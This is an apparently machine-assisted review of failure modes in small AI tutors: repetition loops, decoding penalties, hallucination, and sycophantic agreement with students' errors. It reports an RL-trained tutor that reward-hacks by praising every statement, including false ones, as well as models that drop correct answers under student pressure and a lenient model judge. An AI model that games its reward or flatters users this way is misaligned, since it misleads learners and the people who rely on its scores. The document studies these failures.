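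With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the chance of giving the same reply twice would be 0.34. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, use this sum of squares, called the collision probability, to explain why some training makes models repeat themselves. The sum is at least e^(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the replies, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. For the first tutor, *H* is 0.64, so the minimum is 0.53. Training that concentrates probability on one reply lowers *H* and so increases repetition, unless the model also learns to react to what the student writes.

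Reinforcement learning often concentrates probability in this way. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths problems with a single attempt at each, then tested it with up to five attempts, replying "try again" after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it never solved. Petukhova and colleagues' preference training also compared single replies, so it might have a similar effect, but they did not test their tutors over several turns.

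In a real conversation, the student's complaint about a failed explanation is part of the model's input, and it may make a small model more likely to repeat that explanation. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters that operated office software by writing commands, for example to create a calendar event. Adding a failed command and its error message to the conversation raised the average probability of the same command, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54.

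To find the cause, Gumaan also tried a neutral message that acknowledged the command without reporting success or failure. This splits the change in the logarithm of the command's probability into two parts:

ln *p*(after failure) − ln *p*(before) = [ln *p*(after neutral message) − ln *p*(before)] + [ln *p*(after failure) − ln *p*(after neutral message)]

The first bracket measures the effect of having the command in the conversation, and the second measures the effect of adding the error message saying it failed. For SmolLM2 1.7B, the model in the Rice biology tutor, the total was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from the presence of the command. The error message added the other 2.2 instead of reducing the total, perhaps because it repeated parts of the command. Across the models, the presence of the command accounted for 83% of the effect.

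How often a model repeated the failed command exactly depended heavily on its family. With greedy decoding, the three SmolLM2 models did so in 27% to 43% of cases, while the two Qwen models and Llama 3.2 1B did so in 3% or fewer. The effect was weaker in larger models within a family, and Gumaan did not test any above 1.7 billion parameters. Explanations are also much longer than commands, so these numbers may not carry over to tutoring. But they suggest why a very small tutor might answer "I still don't understand" by repeating the same explanation.

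Replacing a failed command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the repetition effect and almost eliminated exact repeats. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands did not usefully reduce their probability. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then saw the same input and produced the same output.

A tutor's software could replace the rejected explanation with a note such as "explained the formula with a worked example, student still confused". The model would lose the exact wording, so it could not answer a question about the second line of that example unless the software kept a copy.

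### From repeating to inventing

Fixing repetition can produce errors that are harder to see than the repetition itself. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts. They asked for lists longer than the number of true answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. After the five real colours, a model can stop, repeat itself or make something up.

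Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also invented more. Longer training and instruction tuning shifted models in the same direction. When the prompt did not demand 25 items, repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models grew, and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats.

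This could make a larger model's failures harder for a student to catch. A student can see that "blue, yellow, blue, yellow" is broken, but one who doesn't remember the colors of the rings would see nothing wrong with a list that adds purple.

Duan and colleagues later found no significant link between size and looping across the models they tested. Qwen3 looped on 29% of their tasks at 8 billion parameters and on 31% at 32 billion. Two reasoning models of nearly the same size, both distilled from versions of DeepSeek-R1, looped on 62% and 15%. These results show that a larger model won't always loop less. They don't necessarily contradict those of Pipis and colleagues, who compared models within families on different problems and with greedy decoding.

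Mahaut and Franzon also question whether repetition is always a response to missing knowledge. When repetition followed ordinary text, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the first cycle. When the researchers instead put two copies of a sentence in the prompt, the probability began low and rose as the model picked up the pattern. Different internal components were active in the two cases. Some repetition therefore comes from strong predictions rather than a shortage of plausible ones.

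Many newer models can also abstain, which is better than repeating or inventing text. In the study by Ivgi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B often ended its lists early, while the older Pythia models rarely did. But nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more when they were told to give only the facts they were sure of. The shift from repetition to hallucination therefore seems to be a real tendency in the models of 2023 and 2024. It is less clear how far it holds for reasoning models, because neither Pipis and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues counted hallucinations.

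### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy for loops is to add randomness by raising the temperature. Pipis and colleagues found that looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. A school that sets the temperature to zero to get consistent answers therefore makes loops more likely. Raising the temperature is less effective against digit loops, which Duan and colleagues still found at a temperature of 1.

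Random sampling reduces repetition but doesn't supply the knowledge the model lacks. The tutor in the earlier example assigns a probability of 0.3 to restating the formula and 0.14 to each of five hints. At a temperature of 1, it would restate the formula 30% of the time, give the right hint 14% of the time and give a hint for a mistake the student hadn't made 56% of the time. It would need about seven replies on average to reach the right hint, while a teacher who chose that hint 70% of the time would need about one and a half.

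The maze experiment showed a similar drawback. With varied training walks and a temperature of 1, the network took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72% of trials.

Ivgi and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia repeated itself less as they raised its temperature, but it also invented more facts and gave fewer correct answers. This is probably because random sampling sometimes skips a correct token that greedy decoding would pick.

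### Penalties, and the numbers a tutor has to reuse

Most software for running local models can also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A repetition penalty divides a positive score by a constant θ, or multiplies a negative one by it. Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the score *z* of a token that has already appeared *c* times:

new score = *z* − *a* − *b* × *c*

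Here *a* is the presence penalty, which stays the same no matter how often the token has appeared, and *b* is the frequency penalty, which grows with each use. N-gram blocking is stricter and prevents the model from repeating any sequence of *n* tokens.

These methods do not distinguish a loop from a number that the tutor needs again. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more selective. It looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text, and penalises only the token that would continue the match. If *m* tokens match, it subtracts

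λ × β^(*m* − *L*)

from that token's score, provided that *m* is at least *L*. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, set λ to 0.8, β to 1.75 and *L* to 2. The penalty is then 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and about 70 for ten, which makes a long loop practically impossible. Matches stop at certain characters, such as line breaks and colons, so that the model can reuse a layout.

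An invented example shows how each method could harm a tutor. The tutor is explaining the area of a circle of radius 3 again and has just written "3² =". The correct next token, "9", has a score of 6.0, and the wrong token "6" has a score of 5.2. The conversation already contains "9" four times, including once in "3² = 9", but no "6". Suppose "3² = 9" is four tokens long and follows different text each time it appears.

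| Method | Score of "9" | Score of "6" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Presence penalty, *a* = 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Frequency penalty, *b* = 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Blocking of four-token repeats | forbidden | 5.2 | 6 |
| DRY | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6 |

Four of the five methods make the tutor write that 3² is 6, the same mistake a student makes by reading r² as r times 2. If the gap between the two scores were larger, only blocking would still cause this mistake. DRY fails here because the tutor is correctly repeating a line of working. A developer could prevent this by adding the equals sign to the characters that stop a match, but DRY would then also miss some loops that contain equations.

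Weidmann and colleagues compared these methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of tokens that extended a repeat of at least four tokens. They also tested Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems.

| Method | Tokens that extend a repeat, small models | GSM8K score, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
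| Presence penalty | 11.2% | not reported |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | not reported |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |

Blocking reduced repetition most but lowered the large model's mathematics score by 11 points, while DRY roughly halved repetition with almost no loss in performance. The 4.3% repetition measured under blocking is odd, because a ban on repeating any four tokens should reduce this measure to zero. People who compared replies from Qwen2.5 7B judged DRY better at avoiding loops than no treatment in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. They also preferred DRY's formatting to that of a repetition penalty in 64% of cases, often because the penalty had broken up lists, and disliked it in 8%.

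DRY is probably the best of these methods for a tutor, but the evidence has gaps. Weidmann invented it, and the replies in the main comparison were at most 256 tokens long, too short for the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted. The GSM8K result comes from a 70B model solving one problem at a time. In a small model, the gap in probability between the right number and a wrong one may be narrower, and a long tutoring conversation contains many more lines that the model might need to repeat. A school could test whether DRY causes errors by having the tutor repeat the same correct calculation several times, with and without it.

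DRY also penalizes only exact repetition, so it doesn't prevent a tutor from giving the same unhelpful explanation in different words. It doesn't reduce hallucination either.

### Cutting a loop out of the model's memory

Another approach leaves the scores unchanged until a loop has started. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a loop, this store fills up with copies of the same passage, and the model relies more and more on those copies. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes the copies and lets the model continue.

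LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as a small number of distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, or a long run of tokens with probabilities above 0.9. If it finds at least two of these signs and evidence that the repetition has lasted, it deletes the stored results for the repeated passage but keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and part of the recent text.

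Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using greedy decoding and prompts they wrote to cause loops. LoopGuard cut the share of replies that looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Pruning the store without waiting for a loop left 79.8% of replies looping, so the timing of the pruning matters.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the replies were useful. A reply counted as a loop only if it ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens, so a repetitive reply that ended sooner would not have been counted. Most of the deletions came after 800 to 1,300 tokens, by which time a student would have seen a lot of repeated text. LoopGuard scored 53.6 on a separate test of questions that require combining several documents, compared with 50.5 for the ordinary store, so it does not seem to damage normal answers. Like DRY, it can miss repetition when the model makes the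 same point in different words.

A tutor's replies should rarely need 800 tokens, so a strict length limit would stop many loops sooner. But the student would get a reply that breaks off in the middle, so the software would have to discard it and retry with a different prompt or a higher temperature.

### Training a model to try something else

Training could address the cause of repetition instead of suppressing it afterwards. In the maze where the network kept returning to the same dead ends, Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of each path by 0.1 once a training walk had visited it. The network trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and reached the goal in every trial. A tutor model could similarly be trained on dialogues in which the teacher switches to a drawing or a simpler case after an explanation fails. A model trained on dialogues that keep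 using the same phrases of praise learns to repeat them.

Another method, DITTO, trains a model on artificially repeated sentences to make each further repeat less likely. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, DITTO greatly reduces repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Liu and colleagues trained small models over several turns. After each wrong answer, the model received the message "try again", for up to five attempts. The reward for a whole conversation was

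reward = γ^*t* − λ × (1 − *E*/*T*)

where *t* is the attempt on which the model gave the correct answer, *E* is the number of different answers it gave and *T* is the number of attempts. The first term is zero if it never succeeded. With γ at 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.125 on the third. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8 × λ, while five different wrong answers cost nothing.

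Qwen2.5 3B solved 88.5% of maths problems within five attempts when trained over several turns, compared with 79.7% when trained on single attempts. All five models tested, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, improved on these problems. When the reward included the penalty, the share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

The reward scores a new wrong answer higher than a repeated one, which makes sense for a model searching for a solution that a program can check. A tutor trained this way might learn to follow a failed explanation with a new but false one, so its reward would also need a term for whether each explanation is true.

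## Stock praise and agreement with a student's mistakes

A tutor trained without any reward for truth can learn empty praise and false agreement together. In an appendix to *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) describe such a case. Their main system chooses the order of topics and leaves the conversation to an existing language model, but here they used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen2.5-7B into a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

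After the model talked to a simulated student, the larger Qwen2.5-14B read the whole conversation and gave one point for each of five teaching qualities: managing how much the student has to take in, getting the student to work actively, prompting reflection, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The score did not depend on whether the tutor's statements were true or whether it corrected mistakes.

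The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares the scores of several attempts from the same starting point:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes conversations with a positive advantage more likely. If four conversations score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the best has an advantage of +1.4 and the worst has one of −1.4. If two conversations score 4 and one of them confirms a false statement, training reinforces both equally.

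The trained model began almost every turn with a phrase like "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...". Tio and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The opener fits anything a student writes, and the judge may have scored repeating the student's words as adapting to the learner. Tio and colleagues read the output informally, without counting the openers, found the tutor formulaic, and decided not to use it in deployed systems.

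### A lesson on the Pythagorean theorem

In one sample conversation, the simulated student told the trained tutor that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides. This works only for right triangles. With short sides of 3 and 4, the theorem gives a third side of 5 and a perimeter of 12, but if those two sides meet at 60 degrees, the third side is about 3.6 and the perimeter is about 10.6.

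The tutor called the claim "a great insight", repeated it and asked whether the theorem applies to right triangles specifically. The question hints at the missing condition, but a student who has just been praised has little reason to read it as a correction. The student then guessed that the theorem works for most triangles, and maybe best with a 90-degree angle. The tutor called this a great insight too and asked about the sides of a right triangle.

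The original Qwen2.5-7B also praised the false claim that *a*² + *b*² = *c*² holds for any triangle. But it followed the praise with a question about why the formula applies specifically to right triangles, so the student could at least learn of that restriction.

A student told Google's LearnLM that a right triangle has a 90-degree angle and three equal sides. LearnLM confirmed the part about the angle and questioned the part about the sides. The student then said that some right triangles might have all equal sides, which is impossible, but LearnLM praised the "great clarification" and moved on to the names of the sides. Tio and colleagues present this conversation as an example of gentle correction. They shortened the tutors' turns, so LearnLM's full reply may have corrected the mistake, but the printed version does not.

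### Counting agreeable inaccuracies

Tio and colleagues use the term agreeable inaccuracy for a reply in which the tutor affirms, or fails to correct, a student's false statement. Their example is a tutor that praises a student for saying that ice freezes at 32°C, when water freezes at 0°C, or 32°F. They had GPT-4.1 look for such replies in conversations from six models:

| Model | Agreeable inaccuracies | Words | Per 1,000 words |
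|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained by Tio and colleagues | 40 | 148,063 | 0.27 |
| TutorRL, thinking version | 27 | 77,755 | 0.35 |
| TutorRL | 9 | 22,880 | 0.39 |
| SocraticLM | 83 | 134,749 | 0.62 |
| Llama, no tutor training | 1 | 804 | 1.24 |
| Qwen, no tutor training | 1 | 679 | 1.47 |

SocraticLM's rate is more than twice that of the newly trained tutor. But words are a poor unit for this rate, because a tutor could cut its rate by a third just by adding 20 words of praise to every 40-word reply. A better measure would be the share of students' false statements that the tutor leaves uncorrected. The definition may also be too strict for tutors that teach by asking questions, since a good one may ask the student to test a false claim before correcting it in the next turn.

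The two untrained models seem to do worst, but each rate is based on a single error. For the untrained Qwen, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 8.2 errors per 1,000 words, which includes every other rate in the table. A model with the trained tutor's rate of 0.27 would make at least one error in about one in six samples of 679 words. So we can't tell from the table whether tutor training makes agreeable inaccuracies more or less common, although Tio and colleagues describe the rate as elevated.

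They attribute this to developers rewarding these tutors for encouragement and penalising discouraging remarks, so that "That's a good try" scores higher than "That's not correct". This is plausible, but it only loosely fits how the tutors were trained. SocraticLM learned from example dialogues, and the published reward for TutorRL has no term for encouragement. Encouragement is not one of the five qualities either, though a judge may well see warmth as a sign of several of them. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training a second tutor with a sixth point for correctness and comparing the two.

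### Whether warmth causes false agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, ran a controlled comparison of this kind, though not with tutors. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgments.

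The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the gap was 11 points. It was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness, which is a concern for tutoring because a student who has just failed a test may be sad.

To check whether fine-tuning in general caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the larger models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Most warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except Llama 8B, the only small model. It lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so some of its extra errors may reflect lost knowledge.

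This is good evidence that training for a warm style can make a model agree with false statements, even when the training doesn't reward agreement. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on the two models tested that way.

### When a student suggests an answer

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an October 2025 blog post, *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra warns that a chatbot's accuracy can rise or fall by 15 points depending on which answer a student mentions. The figure comes from Arvin's *Check My Work?* (2025).

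Arvin gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each in five versions. In one version the student suggested nothing. In the others, the student asked about the correct answer, asked about a wrong one, hesitated between a correct and a wrong one, or hesitated between two wrong ones. The models replied with a single letter, which Arvin compared with the answer key. The table shows how often a suggestion changed a model's answer.

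| Model | Changed to an answer the student mentioned | Changed to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of the questions correctly when the prompt suggested no answer. Its accuracy rose to about 83% when the prompt suggested the right answer and fell to about 53% when it suggested a wrong one. A student who proposes a wrong answer is therefore less likely to get the right one from the model than a student who proposes none.

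Arvin suggests that more capable models are better at resisting a student's wrong suggestion because they can rule out implausible answers. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 63.7% and gave C 20.7%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, B fell to 1% and C rose to 98.9%, so the ratio of C to B increased roughly 300-fold. If the ratio increased by the same factor in another model, that model would still favor B only if it had initially given B more than 300 times the probability of C.

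A model may also repeat a student's mistake just because the mistake is in the conversation. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) raises this possibility. In its study, 60 adults ranked items for survival scenarios and then discussed them with GPT-4o. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items on average. Training people to ask for criticism made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as they had, but no less likely to include it.

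Gumaan found a similar pattern with failed commands, where most of the repetition came simply from the command being in the conversation. If copying is part of the problem, making the model less eager to please would not fully solve it. A tutor could instead work out its own answer first, as the one in *Sherpa* does.

### When a student pushes back

A tutor may correct a mistake and then withdraw the correction when the student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with misconceptions from six school and university subjects. The simulated student stated a misconception, received a reply and then objected in one of three ways: using advanced jargon from the wrong context, citing notes or a teacher, or asking the tutor not to say the answer was wrong.

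GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each agreed with the student's misconception in about 14% of cases. Appeals to feelings worked more often on GPT-5.2 (18.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for Claude), while jargon worked more often on Claude (17.9%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2). Appeals to authority worked about equally well on both. How confidently the student stated the misconception made little difference to GPT-5.2.

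The two models also served as judges. GPT-5.2 passed every one of its own replies, including 322 that counted as giving way after Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the disagreements. It also missed most of Claude's failures, so it seems to have been lenient about warm, hedged replies whichever model wrote them. A judge like this would be a poor source of reward for training a tutor, because it would pass replies that training should discourage.

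Sycophancy can also hurt a student who is right. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses (frames of straight bars). The student insisted that the work must be wrong because friends, a professor and the answer key all had a different result. On problems they had solved by themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions.

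A model's skill at solving the problems was a weak guide to how often it rejected correct solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems, but it rejected a quarter of the correct solutions to the ones it had solved. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test how the models judged correct work when asked neutrally, so some rejections may come from a habit of finding fault rather than from agreeing with the student. The student's message also asked where the mistake was and told the model not to say that the work looked right, which is about as much pressure as a student could apply.

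### Whether a larger model agrees less

In Arvin's study, the cheaper models in each family agreed with students' mistakes more often. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but the mini and nano versions are presumably smaller. Size or capability alone doesn't explain the results, though, since the newer and generally more capable GPT-4.1 agreed with mistakes more often than GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training increased errors at every model size they tested.

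The three open-weight models in the truss study rejected 34.6% of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves, compared with 12.4% for the closed models. None of the three is small, so these figures don't compare small models with large ones. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) included ten open-weight models, some of them small, ranging from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It measured a much wider range of teaching failures, such as giving away answers and reinforcing misconceptions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced some kinds of failure and increased others.

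A small model is therefore probably easier to sway, mainly because it has lower confidence in its answers, but a larger one may still be swayed. Lane and Kageler similarly found that model family seemed to matter more than size for tutoring quality in general.

Longer conversations may be riskier. Mishra argues that small agreements build on one another until the student has a serious misunderstanding. Hazra and colleagues found that the rate of failures they class as pedagogical rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% over several turns. They wrote the longer conversations to push the tutor towards failure step by step, so an ordinary lesson would probably produce fewer of these failures.

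### Measuring repeated moves

Software can easily find a tutor that keeps writing "That's a great insight!" It is harder to catch one that alternates between "Lovely thinking!" and "Good point!", because the words differ while the tutor makes the same move. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measure repetition at the level of moves. They studied emotional support rather than tutoring, and used ten tactics such as validating feelings, giving advice and asking questions. Trained classifiers labelled the tactics in each sentence. The stickiness of a tactic is the chance that it reappears in the next reply:

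stickiness = P(tactic in this reply | tactic in the previous reply)

Stickiness averaged 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The models also reused more word pairs from one reply to the next, but models and people scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. People tended to be less willing to talk to the model again after stickier conversations, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The human and model conversations came from different collections, so part of the gap may reflect what people bring to a chatbot.

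If a tactic appears in 80% of replies, it will also appear by chance in about 80% of the replies that come right after one containing it. Zhan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a tactic appears when the previous reply did not contain it. The two rates were close for people and far apart for the models.

In the Pythagorean conversation, all three of the trained tutor's printed turns open warmly, repeat the student's words and end with a question. Each move has a stickiness of 1. Ending every turn with a question is fine, since the tutor is supposed to teach by asking questions. The praise is a problem because it follows both right and wrong statements, so the student learns nothing from it. A school could check for this by comparing how often a tutor praises correct answers with how often it praises wrong ones.

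In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam. The prompt asked for positive, motivating language throughout, and stock praise such as "Well done!" appeared in 68% of the 276 replies they analysed in detail. The praise was still partly informative, because it appeared far more often after answers with full marks than after answers with none.

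Training can reduce stickiness. Zhan and colleagues rewarded models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for empathy and for changing tactics between replies. They measured the change as

novelty = Σ *Q*(*k*) × ln[*Q*(*k*)/*P*(*k*)]

where *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of tactic *k* in the previous and current replies, after adding 0.1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a tutor's previous reply had one sentence of praise and one question. With ten possible tactics, another reply of praise and a question scores 0, while a worked example and a question score 0.80. The best version of the training cut the 4B model's stickiness by 26% and also improved its empathy scores. A tutor would need a reward for accuracy as well.

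### Praise that still corrects

There are good reasons to want a warm tutor. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) summarises research in which praising a student's process worked better than praising cleverness or good marks. Expert tutors advise against direct criticism and prefer to help students find their own mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that blunt correction can make some students give up, and that deferring to a teacher's notation or conventions is often right. They object only when the tutor confirms a misconception or makes the correction vague under pressure.

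*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how people and seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3, replied to the same student mistakes. The models were more polite than expert tutors and less often challenged students to reconsider an answer. Replies that challenged students more tended to get higher ratings for teaching quality, while more polite replies tended to get lower ones. The ratings covered finding the mistake and guiding the student, and did not score politeness itself.

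A tutor can correct mistakes without seeming unkind. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language-model tutor stepped in after each error and guided the student to the right answer. Students learned more, became more interested and felt less frustrated. They also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the learning. Explaining the error without this guidance did not reliably work better than just showing the correct answer.

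Guidance for human tutors in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) says that praise should be truthful, specific and earned, and that a repeated "great job" loses its meaning. A tutor following this advice could tell the student who thought the theorem worked for any triangle, "You're right that two sides can be enough to find the third. But this theorem only works if the triangle has a right angle. If sides of 3 and 4 meet at a right angle, how long is the third side?"

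This reply praises something true, states what is wrong and leaves the calculation to the student. A gentler tutor might first ask the student to draw sides of 3 and 4 meeting at 60 degrees and measure the third side. That also works, as long as the tutor doesn't praise the false claim or change the subject before the student has corrected it.

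## How tutors are tested, and what the tests miss

To find out whether a tutor will correct students' mistakes or praise them, a school has to test the tutor or rely on someone else's test. In *CSTutorBench*, one of the few tests meant for comparing small models, Lane and Kageler tested 11 models of 4 to 120 billion parameters as programming tutors for middle-school students. The models' accuracy scores ranged from 41% to 94% of the available points. What these scores mean for a student depends on the scenarios, scoring rules, judge and conversation length.

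### The scenario

CSTutorBench covers one exercise in VEX VR, where students program a virtual robot by dragging blocks together on screen. The robot has to collect rubbish from a coral reef. Lane and Kageler wrote 17 questions about it, based on mistakes they had seen students make. In one question, the robot keeps stopping. The student has tried a loop that repeats ten times and then one that repeats 100 times, but the program probably needs a loop that never ends. The model receives each version of the program and writes a single reply.

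A narrow test like this can check facts that a general one would miss. One such fact is that a Drive Forward block starts the robot moving and the program continues immediately to the next block, which a beginner may not expect. Skill at writing code was a poor predictor of skill at tutoring here. Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming, earned only 52% of the points overall.

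The test has only 17 questions, so if a single reply drops from full marks to none for accuracy, the model's accuracy score falls by six points. Lane and Kageler also scored only one reply per question from each model under each prompt. A small model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so a second run could change the order of models with similar scores.

The choice of scenarios also limits which errors a test can reveal. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to mark tutors' replies automatically. Every dialogue involves a student's mistake in mathematics, so the results can't measure how often a tutor finds fault with correct work. CSTutorBench has one question where the tutor should confirm that the student's work is right without inventing problems. Seven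 of the 11 models earned no points on it, and only Qwen3.5 9B earned full marks. One question is too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason to include more questions of this kind.

It isn't always clear that the student has made a mistake. In the dialogue that caused the most trouble in the competition, seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each is supposed to get "the same number of each dessert". The student works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies per person, then objects that these numbers differ. GPT-4 confirmed the three numbers, and the annotators gave its reply the lowest mark on every scale. A human expert answered 18, the total number of desserts per person, and got the top mark for locating the mistake. Kochmar and colleagues call the problem subtly ambiguous, so a tutor could lose marks here for a sensible answer.

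### What the rubric counts

CSTutorBench scores each reply on a rubric of eight criteria, each worth up to two points. Seven apply to every question: brevity, vocabulary, accuracy, formatting, tone, a clear next step, and attention to the student's own situation. The eighth depends on the type of question, and might be giving a hint instead of the solution or building on what the student has already tried.

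A reply gets full marks for accuracy only if it makes no incorrect claim about the blocks, the sensors or the robot's physics. Each of the 17 replies can earn two accuracy points, for a total of 34, so the published percentages show roughly how many replies contained an error. For example, a model that lost five points made errors in at least three replies and at most five.

| Model | Overall score | Accuracy score | Replies with an inaccuracy (of 17) |
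|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 94% | 1 or 2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79% | 85% | 3 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 77% | 76% | 4 to 8 |
| Nemotron 120B | 73% | 85% | 3 to 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72% | 71% | 5 to 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 47% | 9 to 17 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49% | 41% | 10 to 17 |

Qwen3.5 9B scored higher overall than the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. The two tied on accuracy, which is a good result for Qwen, a model that runs on a laptop. The published percentages work out to 216 of 272 points for Qwen and 198 for Nemotron. Of Qwen's 18-point lead, seven points came from brevity, five from tone and five from building on the student's earlier attempts.

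Accuracy makes up an eighth of the total score. In theory, a tutor that said something false in every reply could still score 87.5%, so a school worried about hallucination should look at the accuracy column rather than the ranking.

Lane and Kageler tried two prompts. The first had about 50 words of teaching instructions. The second had about 400, and included instructions to mention what was working before discussing an error and to guide the student instead of stating the fix. It also added facts about the sensors and blocks that the models had got wrong. Ten of the 11 models improved, by 11 points on average. Scores for tone rose by about 19 points and those for the question-specific criteria by about 18, but accuracy rose by only 4 to 7 points.

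The small gain in accuracy is surprising, because the second prompt contained some of the missing facts. Accuracy fell slightly in some models. Lane and Kageler suggest that the longer instructions may have used up the models' limited capacity on teaching style. They wrote the second prompt after seeing the failures on these 17 questions and tested it on the same questions, so all the gains may be smaller on new ones.

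The BEA competition used a rubric that Maurya and colleagues developed for MRBench, an earlier collection of tutors' replies to mistakes in mathematics. The rubric covers whether the reply notices the mistake, points to where it is, offers useful guidance and makes the next step clear. Annotators marked each of these "yes", "to some extent" or "no". They did not separately mark whether everything in the reply was true, so a tutor could do well while misquoting a number from the problem.

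### Judges that mark too generously

People are the most trusted judges, but they are slow and expensive. Lane and Kageler therefore looked for a language model to do the judging, starting with small ones. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, gave Gemma 3 27B's replies 91% to 96% of the available points, depending on the set-up, while a person gave the same replies 61%. A school that used Phi-4 to check its own tutor offline would conclude that almost nothing was wrong.

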